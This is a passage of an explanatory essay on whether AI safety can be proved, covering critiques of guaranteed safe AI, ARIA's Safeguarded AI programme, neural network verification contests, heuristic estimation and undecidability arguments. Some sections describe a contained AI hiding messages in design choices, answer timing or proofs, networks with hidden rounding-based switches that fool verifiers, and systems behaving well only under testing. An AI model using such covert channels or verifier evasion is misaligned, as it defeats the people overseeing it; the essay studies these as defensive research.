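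One critic offered to bet that some everyday phenomenon would turn out to need unknown physics. The critic's stronger objection was that nobody can calculate most everyday phenomena from the fundamental equations. Someone who knew quantum field theory but had never seen water freeze could not work out the forms that ice takes under pressure. Engineers instead use approximations fitted to experiments, with one set for optical fibres and another for friction.

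Omohundro replied that a proof does not have to follow everything that happens. Consider a weight on a spring without friction. A simulation must track every swing, but the conservation of energy limits the movement for all time. If the total energy is E and the stiffness of the spring is k, then the distance x from the resting point satisfies:

```
½kx² ≤ E,   so   |x| ≤ √(2E/k)
```

If a weight on a spring has 2 joules of energy and the spring's stiffness is 100 newtons per metre, the weight never moves more than 20 centimetres from its resting point. Dalrymple made a similar point about weather in *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. No model can forecast the weather 15 years ahead, but a good one might support a proof that the probability of three hurricanes at once is below 1 per cent.

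Rowhammer exploits a physical effect that the digital model left out. The attack does not break any known law, which suggests that the completeness of physics is not the main issue. Every usable model leaves out most of physics, so someone has to judge which effects are safe to ignore.

Omohundro's best evidence that engineers can make such judgements comes from bridges, which they build with confidence because they know where their models apply. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, according to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, but better theory later reduced the rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade. However, a hostile AI might search for weaknesses in a way that a river doesn't, so a model that leaves out only rare effects may be good enough for a bridge but not for a memory chip.

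### Approximate models that are still true

Dickson's critique cites the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had formally verified some of its software, but their guarantee did not cover the landing, or even a defective transistor in the computer. Dickson expected guarantees about AI to have the same limits. They would apply to "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world, and even these representations would need more data about the world's current state than anyone could collect.

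Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a software-testing tool with about a million users, made a related objection in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Someone who has proved that a system is safe relative to a model must still convince people that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time listing possible threats and asking directly whether each one is serious.

Nora Ammann, who also co-wrote the paper, answered both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. A model can be very imprecise and still be true. "The temperature will stay below 50 degrees" may be correct even if nobody can predict the temperature or has measured it exactly. The model only has to allow for everything that can really happen, and Ammann calls such a model a sound overapproximation. In the grid example, "demand is at most 180 MW" is a sound overapproximation if demand never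 exceeds that figure. "The lines fail independently" is not, because it rules out the storm.

The drawback of this approach is that the verifier rejects some safe actions. Dickson had argued that nobody could predict whether a new virus is dangerous without simulating an entire human body. Ammann replied that it would be enough to compare every protein the virus makes with every protein on the surface of human cells. If no combination lets the virus into a cell, the virus cannot infect anyone. But this test would also reject some useful gene therapies, because they too have to enter cells.

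Omohundro prefers a simpler rule for machines that make DNA. They would make only sequences on a biosafety board's approved list. The proof would then involve no biology, and a dangerous sequence could get through only if the board had approved it by mistake. Researchers would have to wait for the board to approve any new sequence.

Dickson also asked how a buyer could know that a machine is the one described in the proof. Ammann suggests cryptographic methods that tie a proof to a particular device. She concedes that people must then be able to trust that nobody has tampered with the hardware. Her answer therefore again depends on the physical security that Rowhammer calls into question.

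Engineers can also watch for signs that a model is failing. The grid model might assume winds below 90 kilometres per hour, and a monitor could cancel the repair when the wind approaches that speed. Hatfield-Dodds likes monitoring but commented that it would be pointless if anyone had a real guarantee. That is too strong, because the guarantee depends on the model's assumptions and the monitor checks whether they hold. But monitoring works only when there is some warning. There usually is before a storm, but a Rowhammer attack may not be visible until the data has changed.

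There must also be time to act on the warning. Ammann describes a design that leaves an advanced AI in control only while a simpler, trusted controller could still bring the system back to safety. The verifier needs to check only a few steps ahead, like the filter that kept the household robot away from the stairs. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on verifying the plans of AI agents, found that only monitoring during operation had demonstrated use in real products, and that its guarantees cover only one step or a short period. In one of the studies, blocking most individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead to the task being completed safely.

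Ammann and the other proponents reply more generally that every approach to AI safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that theirs at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to prefer an explicit model to a hidden one, but it does not make the explicit model accurate. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* adds that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans must live in a world predictable enough to model. However, a guarantee has to cover every plan, while an attacker needs to predict only enough to make one plan work and can also use trial and error.

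Hatfield-Dodds's most damaging complaint is that advocates use closed, well-understood settings to argue that guaranteed safe AI is feasible, but use the dangers of powerful AI in general to argue that it is important. Ammann's own list of applications partly confirms this. She thinks the approach suits power grids and supply chains but not chatbots, or problems that depend on what particular people will do. She answers that secure infrastructure would limit the damage a dangerous AI could do, even if no one can verify its conversations. Hatfield-Dodds called the whole agenda "vaporware" and asked for a working demonstration.

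### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) was already paying for an attempt to produce one. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme started in mid-2024 under Dalrymple and is due to end in late 2027. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. Dalrymple hoped this would help build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", a system that verifies its outputs before they take effect.

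The programme changed course in November 2025. Shortly before applications closed, ARIA cancelled a competition to choose teams that would develop specialised AI for use with the programme's mathematical tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon acquire the necessary skills. He had already told colleagues that the competition would more likely than not end without a winner.

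The programme put more effort into the tools instead, and widened their purpose from controlling physical systems to verifying software and hardware and overseeing AI research. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control increasingly send data over the internet instead of dedicated wires, and AI is making skilled attacks on them easier. Work on software could also produce results faster than work on physical systems, which mattered because he now expected AI to change society sooner.

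Ammann, who took over as director, set out the new plan in May 2026 and confirmed that £18 million had moved from machine learning to the tools. Ammann also gave a second reason for the change: international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely to come in time, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient. Its first priority is cybersecurity, where it builds on DARPA's HACMS programme. Verified control of energy and transport systems remains a later goal. Ammann warns that a conventional proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may be out of reach, and that engineers may need other kinds of certificate.

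ARIA dropped the machine-learning work because AI was improving so quickly, and gave up on a consensus about gatekeepers because of international politics. Neither reason is evidence that guaranteed safe AI cannot work. But the new priorities postpone the hardest test, which is whether anyone can model a power grid accurately enough to let a powerful AI run it. A verified firewall would be valuable, but building one would not show that such a model is possible, and Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds already accepted that formal methods work well on software.

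### Questions with only one answer

Dalrymple left the director's post in the spring of 2026 but still thinks that the original idea is technically sound. In the Cognitive Revolution interview he compares unsafe AI to uranium, which is dangerous but useful inside a well-engineered vessel. He thinks it is easy to keep a very capable AI in a secure computer but harder to use its answers safely, because it could hide a message in a design or manipulate the person who reads it. He proposes asking it only questions with a single correct answer and requiring a proof that no other answer is correct.

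Suppose engineers ask for the design of a protective mask with a certain cost, weight and filtering efficiency. If 1,024 designs are equally good, the AI's choice among them can carry 10 bits of information, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. A hundred such requests could carry 1,000 bits, enough for a message of about 125 characters. The engineers therefore add tie-breaking rules. They might ask for the smoothest of the remaining designs, then the one with the most even curvature, and so on through perhaps 50 criteria, until only one design is left. The AI can then only give that design or refuse to answer, so each request conveys at most one bit. Ammann's replies to the critics describe the same method and add that engineers could instead allow a few possible answers and limit the number of bits, which would be easier to prove.

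The method needs further precautions. One commenter on Ammann's post observed that the time an AI takes to answer can also carry information, so the computer should release every answer on a fixed schedule. The AI could also pass information through its choice of proof, because even a unique answer can have many proofs, so only a proof checker should read the proof.

Uniqueness does not fix a bad specification either, since the mask that best meets the specification may be toxic if nobody thought to exclude toxic materials. Dalrymple therefore limits the proposal to cases where people can reliably audit what counts as a hazard. People would also need a good world model, which he thinks thousands or even hundreds of thousands of scientists would have to check with the help of AI.

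When another commenter asked what fraction of economically valuable work has answers of this kind, Dalrymple estimated between 5 and 12 per cent of GDP. He did not explain how he arrived at this range, so it is best treated as an expert's guess. For the 2023 world economy of about $105 trillion, that is between $5 trillion and $13 trillion a year. This would be an enormous benefit from a contained AI, but as Dalrymple says, people could hope to gain far more from AI without such restrictions.

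That difference gives companies and governments a reason to reject the restrictions. Dalrymple considers the original plan no longer politically feasible. It assumed that everyone with enough computing power to be dangerous would agree to use AI safely. He thinks such an agreement stopped being possible in late 2025, when Reuters reported a large Chinese project to replace the chip-making machines of the Dutch company ASML. If China might soon make its own advanced chips, neither China nor the United States has much reason to slow down. Many decision-makers also consider the danger smaller than they once did, and Dalrymple has become more confident in the character of AI models. He still thinks that the two countries could agree to keep the most capable models away from the general public.

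Evidence against one of these claims would not refute the other. The technical claim is a forecast about tools that do not yet exist. In 2022 Dalrymple predicted they would take five to ten years. At the time of the interview, a long account of the mathematics was due in September, but there was nothing anyone could try. A working system for one real power grid or supply chain would be strong evidence for the technical claim, whatever governments decide. The political claim depends on what governments and companies believe about the risks, and Dalrymple concedes that a serious enough accident could still change their minds.

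A single company or country could adopt the unique-answer method without waiting for an agreement, but this would reduce the danger only from its own AI. Hatfield-Dodds pointed out in 2024 that a system built only to answer questions becomes an agent as soon as someone adds a simple loop that repeatedly prompts it for the next action and carries out its replies. Omohundro's proof-checking machines would stop such an agent only where people had installed them, and he acknowledged that his design for a safe world requires every AI to run on the same proven infrastructure.

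## What can be proved about neural networks

An engineer wrote the two lines of the belt controller and could explain each of them. A neural network's behaviour comes instead from training, which adjusts the network's numbers, called parameters, until its outputs score well on a set of examples. Nobody knows what most of the parameters do.

A neural network consists of additions, multiplications and a few other simple operations, so researchers can prove things about it. Since 2020 they have held an annual contest, VNN-COMP, for programs that do this.

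### Bounding a small network

Suppose a toy network takes the brightness x of a single pixel and computes:

```
a = max(0, x - 3)
b = max(0, 3 - x)
score = 1.5 - a - b
```

Here a and b are neurons of the most common type, which output zero when their input is negative. A positive score means "person". The pixel reads 3, so the score is 1.5. The engineers want to prove that the score stays positive if the brightness changes by up to 1, so for every x from 2 to 4.

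The simplest method carries a range of possible values through the network. Since x − 3 lies between −1 and 1, a lies between 0 and 1, and so does b. If both were 1, the score would be −0.5, so the method cannot prove the property, even though it is true. Neuron a reaches 1 only when x is 4, and b reaches 1 only when x is 2, so they can never both be 1. The method misses this because it computes each neuron's range separately, ignoring that both depend on the same pixel.

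The engineers can repair the proof by splitting it into two cases. If x is between 3 and 4, then b is 0 and a is at most 1, so the score is at least 0.5. If x is between 2 and 3, then a is 0 and b is at most 1, so the score is also at least 0.5. Verification tools do the same on a larger scale, splitting cases until they have proved every one or found a counterexample.

Better tools need fewer splits because they bound each neuron with a straight line instead of a fixed number. Between 2 and 4, a is never more than (x − 2)/2, and b is never more than (4 − x)/2. When the tool adds the two lines, x cancels out:

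```
a + b ≤ (x - 2)/2 + (4 - x)/2 = 1,   so   score ≥ 0.5
```

In a larger network the lines fit less well and the slack grows from layer to layer, so the tools still have to split the problem into cases. Each neuron that might be either on or off can double the number of cases. With 300 such neurons, there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

In practice the tools avoid most of these cases. One of the contest's oldest tests uses networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, each with 300 neurons and five inputs. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) recall in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the original checks took from seconds to days and that some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 questions about these networks, with a limit of about two minutes per question.

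### What the tools usually prove

Most theorems about neural networks concern robustness. Engineers take an image that the network labels correctly, let every pixel change by a small amount, and try to prove that the label stays the same. The permitted change is often 1, 2 or 8 steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255.

Even this is hard to achieve for most images. One of the best networks trained for the purpose labels 83.5 per cent of a standard set of small photographs correctly. A tool could prove that the correct label holds under changes of up to 2 steps for 66.0 per cent of the photographs. For a similar network trained to withstand changes of 8 steps, the figures are 57.2 and 35.5 per cent, so training for stronger robustness made the network considerably less accurate.

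Robustness is a much weaker property than trustworthiness, since a network that labels every picture "cat" is perfectly robust. The theorems also apply only to pictures nearly identical to ones that somebody has already labelled, whereas a household robot's camera will constantly produce new pictures. One benchmark for indoor robots, for example, considers camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre. A proof of this kind does not cover what happens when the robot crosses the room or the child puts on a costume.

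Language is harder still, because a word can't be changed by 1 step in 255 as a pixel's brightness can. In one benchmark, a classifier must recognise when a user is asking a chatbot whether it is human, or is asking a medical question. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers. The benchmark's designers rephrased each sentence in several ways and drew a box around the resulting lists. The tools then had to prove that the classifier, which has about 4,000 parameters, gives the right answer for every list in the box. They proved this for 418 of 1,080 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. A counterexample may match no real sentence, so the classifier may be better than these results suggest. But the proofs don't cover the language model that produced the numbers, or rephrasings that fall outside the box.

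### The size of the networks

Neural network verification is growing quickly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists 8 teams and 25 benchmarks. The next year's competition had 13 tools and 30 benchmarks, with 553 networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track. Vibecheck, which its makers built in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

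The largest network was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The winner proved all 18 properties set for this network, which covered changes ranging from a single pixel to the whole image. The benchmark for vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models, used networks of fewer than 80,000 parameters. Its designers kept them small because transformers are hard to verify.

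The largest language models have trillions of parameters. A model with one trillion is about 7,000 times the size of VGG-16 and more than 12 million times the size of those transformers. Even for a small network, no tool can prove a property that is false. On 45 questions about traffic-sign networks with at most 1.8 million parameters, the best tool found 36 counterexamples and no proofs.

The tools also make mistakes. The judges recorded one wrong answer from the winner and 94 from the fourth-place tool. When a tool reports that a property holds, it does not have to supply a formal proof that a separate proof checker could examine. Ladner and colleagues describe such a requirement as a longer-term goal. Until then, anyone who relies on a result has to trust a large, complicated program, much of it written for speed.

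### The network that actually runs

Even a correct proof usually assumes that the network computes with exact numbers, but real computers round them. In the common 32-bit format, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, so 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes to 0 instead of the 1 that the more precise 64-bit format gives. The order of operations also matters, since 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 is 1 in both formats. Graphics chips divide long sums among many processors, and the order of addition can vary with the software, the hardware and even the number of images in a batch.

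In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) showed how an attacker could exploit this. They took a network that reads handwritten digits and added neurons that compute sums like these. The result of the sum determines whether the network works normally or misreads the digits. One altered network, running on a graphics chip, read 98.11 per cent of the digits correctly when it processed them ten at a time, but 0.11 per cent when it processed them one by one.

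The researchers gave five such networks to eight leading verifiers, and every verifier missed at least two of the hidden switches. One of those two never activated on any system the researchers tried, but the other, which responds to the number format, worked as designed.

Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce a switch like this. In an honestly made network, rounding should matter mainly when the score is very close to the dividing line. The attack is more worrying if the network's supplier is untrustworthy or if an AI system chose the parameters. Szász and colleagues think a sound verifier is possible if the network always runs the same way and the verifier matches its order of operations, precision and rounding. The manufacturer would then have to repeat the proof after any change to the chip or software that affected the arithmetic.

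The contest's organisers have not fully solved the problem either. In 2026 a tool could receive full points for a counterexample that failed the exact test but came within 0.0001 of passing, and a rival tool that had reported the same property as proved would also keep its points.

### Shorter proofs from understanding

Bound propagation uses no knowledge of how a network solves its task. Gross and colleagues (2024) tried to use such knowledge in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out which algorithm a network has learned. The researchers studied single-layer transformers trained to pick the largest of several numbers.

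A network that takes four numbers, each from 0 to 63, has 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million. Running the network on all of them proves its exact accuracy, but with ten numbers that would take more than 10¹⁸ runs. If the network works by giving larger numbers more weight and then copying the number with the most weight, a proof could instead compare the weights for each of the 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs, check that the network copies each of the 64 numbers correctly, and combine the results.

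*Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a paper on how to judge interpretability research, describes the general method. A verifier program takes a network's parameters and a proposed explanation, and returns a guaranteed lower bound on the network's accuracy. A poor explanation still gives a valid bound, but one too low to be useful, so the tightness of the bound is also a test of the explanation. A short proof must allow for the worst case in everything it does not check, so it normally gives a looser bound than a long one. Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that understanding the network eases this trade-off, because more faithful explanations led to tighter bounds and shorter proofs.

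The main obstacle was "compounding structureless errors". No explanation of a network accounts for every parameter, so the proof must allow for whatever is left over. If 100 leftover effects can each shift the network's score by up to 0.1 in either direction, they could shift it by 10 in the worst case, where they all act in the same direction. If their directions are unrelated, the total will rarely exceed 2. A network whose correct answer leads by 5 points is then almost certainly right, but the proof cannot show this because it has to allow for the worst case.

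Gross and colleagues proved theorems only about toy networks whose task has an exact definition. Attempts to do the same for real language models have had to replace part of the proof with measurements. *BlockCert* (2025) describes a method that replaces blocks of a model with simpler, explicit versions and bounds the total error. A theorem checked in Lean shows how the errors combine. If each later block can double a difference, an error that passes through 20 of them can grow about a millionfold. For TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, the researchers could not prove tight enough bounds for every block on every input. They used errors measured on sample text instead, and they state that the result is not guaranteed for all inputs.

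*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports a test of whether tiny changes to the numbers inside GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, could alter the next word or word fragment. At one setting, the method certified 54 per cent of the samples with a safety factor of 1.5, but that factor let some false results through. The researchers raised it to 2, which removed the errors they could find and lowered the certified share to 40 per cent. Choosing a safety factor this way may be good engineering, but it does not prove that no errors remain.

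### Estimates instead of proofs

If the worst case is too pessimistic, researchers can assume that the leftover effects are unrelated unless they have a reason to think otherwise. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) set out this approach in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022). ARC calls such reasoning a heuristic argument. It produces an estimate that new information can overturn, whereas a valid proof stays valid.

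Suppose the pixel's brightness in the toy network follows a bell curve around 3 with a standard deviation of 1. The brightness then has no upper or lower limit, so the ranges for a and b are unbounded too, and bound propagation cannot help. But a standard formula gives an average of about 0.40 for each neuron, so the average score is about 0.70. This calculation doesn't require running the network, whereas an average over 100 random runs would typically be off by about 0.06. However, the average doesn't guarantee anything about the score for a particular image, which is negative about 13 per cent of the time.

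For larger networks, ARC's method carries averages, variances and more complicated correlations from each layer to the next, but leaves out the most complicated ones. ARC hopes to estimate the probability of events too rare for testing to reveal. Its paper *Competing with sampling* gives an example in which a catastrophe happens only if three independent conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million, so the probability of catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Random testing would need about 10¹⁸ trials to measure this, but three million are enough to measure the conditions separately and multiply their probabilities. If the conditions share a cause, however, the true probability could be a trillion times that estimate.

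ARC also wants its estimates not to assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a simple analysis of a network predicts an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested, out of about a million possible inputs. A tester would estimate the average at 1. ARC's estimator would put it at about 0.0001 until someone explained why the other inputs should also give 1. This is a sensible precaution against a system that behaves well only when someone is testing it, though it seems perverse for an ordinary program.

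The best results so far are for untrained networks, whose parameters are random numbers. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) shows that ARC's method is more efficient than random testing on wide networks of this kind with a simple layered structure. According to AIcrowd, which is running a contest with ARC to improve the method, it breaks down as the number of layers grows, and trained networks are "remarkably hard". ARC has announced prizes of at least $100,000 for the contest's later rounds.

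Training is the difficult part because it creates structure that makes the presumption of independence fail. ARC plans to detect this structure as it forms and pass it to the estimator. It wants to watch the training because someone could scramble a finished network so thoroughly that nobody could learn anything from its parameters. In a 2026 overview, an ARC researcher writes that the group does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of this step. Heuristic arguments also do not define good behaviour. The researcher writes that the plan needs a mathematical function that scores how good an outcome is, and calls this the most neglected part of the work.

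In the post *returning to arc*, ARC's executive director gives the group about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. The post argues that the work is still worth pursuing because success would greatly reduce the risk of an AI takeover. That may well be right, but success would produce well-founded estimates rather than proof that an AI system is trustworthy.

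### Verifying what the network produces

Another reply, familiar from guaranteed safe AI, is to verify only the small things that the large network produces. Ammann suggests using AI to search for certificates that a verifier can easily check. A classic example is a quantity that behaves like energy, such as the square of a drone's distance from its target. If the drone's controller halves the distance every second, the square falls to a quarter of its value each time, so the drone must approach the target. For a more complicated controller, a large AI could look for a suitable quantity, and a verifier would check that it always falls.

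Current tools can do this on a very small scale. One VNN-COMP benchmark tests whether a controller keeps a simplified drone stable. The drone is a small network that imitates a real drone's motion, and the combined network of controller and drone has only 275 parameters. Two tools settled all 80 questions, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples. The proofs apply to a real drone only as far as the imitation is accurate.

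This reply provides the fourth sense of provable trustworthiness, in which each output passes a check before use. When the output is a controller, a world model can also support a proof about its behaviour (the second sense) or a bound on its risk (the fifth). The reply does not provide the third sense, because the large network's goals remain unexamined, or the first, because good outcomes depend on much more than the checked parts. It also offers no guarantee for outputs that nobody can specify, such as advice. A robot manufacturer could prove that an AI-designed braking controller always stops the robot in time, and still have no proof that the same AI answers honestly about which robots are safe to sell.

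## What undecidability and incompleteness rule out

Better tools may verify larger networks, but some limits apply to every tool. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent set of axioms that a computer could list can settle every question about whole numbers. Five years later Alan Turing proved that no program can work out, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Several writers have concluded from such results that nobody can prove an advanced AI safe. Haider, for example, holds that they "collectively prove the impossibility of AI containment". The theorems are beyond doubt, but most of these arguments draw conclusions that don't follow from them.

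### What the theorems state

Suppose a program H could always predict whether a program stops. Someone could then write a program that runs H on its own code and does the opposite of what H predicts, looping forever if H predicts that it stops and stopping if H predicts that it runs forever. H would be wrong about this program, so no such H exists. Computer scientists call a yes-or-no question undecidable if no program answers it correctly in every case. The question of whether a program stops is undecidable and is known as the halting problem.

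In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to almost everything people want to know about software. Rice's theorem covers any property of a program's behavior, rather than its code, that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can decide such a property for every program. The theorem applies to "never turns on the gas", for example, but not to "has fewer than 100 lines".

Suppose a checker could tell whether any given program ever turns on the gas. To find out whether some program X stops, we could write a new program that runs X in isolation and then turns on the gas. The new program turns on the gas exactly when X stops, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

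Gödel's first incompleteness theorem shows that any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic, and whose axioms a computer can list, can neither prove nor disprove some statement about whole numbers. Rice's theorem implies a similar gap for statements about programs. Suppose such a system proved nothing false and could settle, for every program, whether it ever turns on the gas. A computer could then search all possible proofs until it found the one that settles the question, which would make it the checker that Rice's theorem rules out. So for every such system that proves nothing false, there is a harmless program that it cannot prove harmless. The programs it leaves unsettled must be harmless, because running a harmful program for long enough proves that it is harmful.

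None of this puts any particular useful program beyond proof. The conveyor belt controller and the seL4 kernel both have proofs, and Rice's theorem doesn't conflict with either. The theorem rules out a checker that works for every program, but each individual program has a trivial checker that works for it, because either "always answer yes" or "always answer no" gives the right answer.

Even a short program can be hard to prove safe. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. Nobody has found one below 4 × 10¹⁸, but the conjecture remains unproved, so nobody can yet prove that the program leaves the safe shut. If the safe only needs to stay shut, an engineer can ensure this by leaving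 out the instruction to open it.

### From "no checker" to "no safe AI"

In 2006 Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, sketched an argument that nobody could prove that an AI is friendly. According to the blog Nintil, the sketch was not solid. In a rough reconstruction by a reader of the blog, proving that a system is both powerful and safe would include proving that it is powerful, which incompleteness prevents.

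Legg (2006), in *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, showed that Gödel's incompleteness theorem limits the mathematical analysis of prediction algorithms beyond a moderate level of complexity. Very powerful predictors exist, but mathematicians cannot discover them by proving that they work.

This limits proofs that a system will succeed, but many safety proofs don't need to show success. A controller verified to keep a robot below 0.5 metres per second does so however capable the robot is. As Nintil's reader suggests, a theorem could also take the form "if this system is powerful, then it is safe". Legg's idea applies more strongly to proofs about outcomes. For example, proving that an AI in charge of a hospital will keep its patients alive would require proving that it is good at medicine.

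Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, start from the halting problem instead. They imagine a function, Harm(R, D), that decides whether program R would harm humans when given the input D. A controller would run R only if the answer was no. They generously assume that someone has already defined harm perfectly. Then they construct this program:

```
HaltHarm(T, I):
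    run program T on input I
    harm humans
```

The second step happens only if T stops, so Harm would solve the halting problem. No such function can exist for all programs.

To apply this to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that it can run any program and that its input is the state of the world. But a system that can run any program may still have provable limits. seL4 runs whatever programs its users load, and its proof shows that none of them can change another's data without authorisation. The proof is about the barriers between programs, so it didn't require predicting what the programs would do. Haider's definition of complete control includes being able to predict everything the AI does, which a safety proof doesn't require either.

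Alfonseca and colleagues also use a very demanding definition of containment, in which the controller must stop every harmful action and allow every harmless one. A controller that blocks everything is easy to write and meets the first requirement. The theorem rules out only a controller that always meets both. They infer that people must accept some small rate of error, but engineers can choose which kind of error to accept. If a checker approves a program only when it has a valid proof of harmlessness, the checker's only errors are rejections of harmless programs, as long as the proofs' assumptions hold.

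Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that formal verification avoids undecidability by restricting the kinds of program it handles, and give train scheduling as an example. They dismiss the approach for superintelligence because such a machine would use a general-purpose programming language, have powerful sensors and work on problems like epidemics and climate change. The language is no obstacle, since the verified kernel seL4 is written in one. The sensors and the problems are serious obstacles because verification would require modelling the world and defining harm, but these difficulties are familiar and computability theory doesn't make them worse.

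They also concede that nobody can prove that opening a smartphone app won't eventually lead to nuclear war, and that people sensibly use their phones anyway. They doubt the same confidence would be justified with a superintelligence, but acknowledge that computability theory cannot settle this.

### A program that contradicts its judge

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove a theorem that sounds much more damaging: no AI system can be safe, trusted and an AGI all at once. They define the three terms as follows:

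- A system is safe if it never makes a false claim. It may always answer "don't know".
- A system is trusted if people assume that it is safe.
- A system is an AGI if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has at least some chance of solving it too.

The problem they set is to judge whether a program is "well-behaved", which means that it stops on every input. Call the AI system A, and suppose for simplicity that A always stops and always gives the same answer to the same question. Now consider this program:

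```
1  program G:
2      if A(G) = "well-behaved":
3          repeat forever
4      else:
5          return 0
```

Line 1 names the program so that it can refer to itself. Line 2 runs A on G's own code. If A returns "well-behaved", line 3 sends G into an endless loop, so the answer is false and A is not safe. A safe A must therefore return something else, in which case G skips to line 4, reaches line 5 and stops. G is then well-behaved, so "not well-behaved" would also be false, and a safe A can only return "don't know".

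Anyone who trusts A can follow this reasoning and conclude that G is well-behaved. A human has then solved a problem that A cannot solve, so A is not an AGI.

The full proof also covers systems that answer at random or never finish. The program G now receives another program, P, and a purported record of A examining P, instead of running A itself. If the record is genuine and ends with A approving P, G runs P on the same input and returns "Not" followed by P's output. Otherwise G stops. If there were a genuine record of A approving G, someone could give G that record and G's own code. G's output would then have to be "Not" followed by that same output, which is impossible. A therefore has no chance of approving G. But if A is safe, G is well-behaved, because it only runs programs that A has correctly approved.

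The human's one advantage in this contest is the assumption that A is safe. A can work out that G is well-behaved if A is safe, and it goes wrong only if it also assumes its own safety and concludes that G is well-behaved. The same limit applies to people. A program could ask a mathematician named Alice whether it will stop, then loop forever if she says yes by tomorrow and stop otherwise. If Alice never makes a false claim, she cannot say yes by then, but an AI that trusts her can see that the program will stop. Panigrahy and Sharan don't claim that human reasoning is superior in general.

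The argument does show that if A approves every program its axioms prove well-behaved, any proof that A is safe must use axioms that A does not have. If A's own axioms proved that A is safe, they would also prove that G is well-behaved, so A would approve G and be wrong. Löb's theorem creates a related difficulty when an AI has to trust its own successor.

The rest depends on the definitions, which count a system as safe if it never makes a false claim. That is different from never doing harm. A household robot that gives the wrong answer about G hurts nobody but counts as unsafe, while a system that gives accurate instructions for making a poison counts as safe. Panigrahy and Sharan also consider a weaker requirement, that the probabilities a system gives must be within 0.25 of the true ones. Even then, if the system always stops, there is a program that stops with a probability of at least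 99 per cent and about which the system can never give an answer. This requirement also applies to every program separately, so a system that was wrong about a single contrived program and right about everything else would fail it.

The definition of AGI is just as strict, because a single failure disqualifies a system. No human meets it, since every mathematician has failed to solve problems that other people have solved. A system that could prove the Riemann hypothesis but answered "don't know" about G would not qualify. If "AGI" instead means as good as human experts at the work people want done, the theorem does not rule out a system that is safe, trusted and an AGI.

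The version of the paper published at FORC 2026, a conference on responsible computing, is titled *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*. In it, Panigrahy and Sharan replace "safe" with "accurate" and "AGI" with "human-level reasoning", more modest terms that fit the mathematics better. They also extend the proof to other program behaviour, as Rice did for the halting problem. If a system must judge whether programs ever enter a "harmful" state, there is again a harmless program that people who trust the system can prove harmless but the system cannot. This result is closer to the ordinary meaning of safety, but it limits how well a system can judge other programs, not how safely it can behave. Panigrahy and Sharan add that the system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

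### Designing systems that can be checked

Omohundro responds to arguments from undecidability by arguing that systems can be designed to be verifiable. Rice's theorem applies to a checker that must judge any program it is given. Engineers have an easier task because they choose the program. If they cannot tell whether a search will end, for example, they can make it stop after a million steps.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) concludes that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, but that people can construct AIs from a set that is provably aligned. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), by the same four researchers, argues for AI systems that always stop and have a finite range of inputs, because someone could in principle check every case.

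"Resolve" is accurate as a statement about computability, but it overstates what is possible in practice. A language model that reads 1,000 words from a vocabulary of 50,000 and outputs one more word always stops, but it has about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible inputs, too many to check one by one. Stopping also doesn't make a program safe, since it can cause harm before it stops. Some programs with excellent proofs, including the belt controller, are meant to run indefinitely. Verification is feasible when a program has a structure that allows a short proof, and a guarantee of stopping is only sometimes part of that structure.

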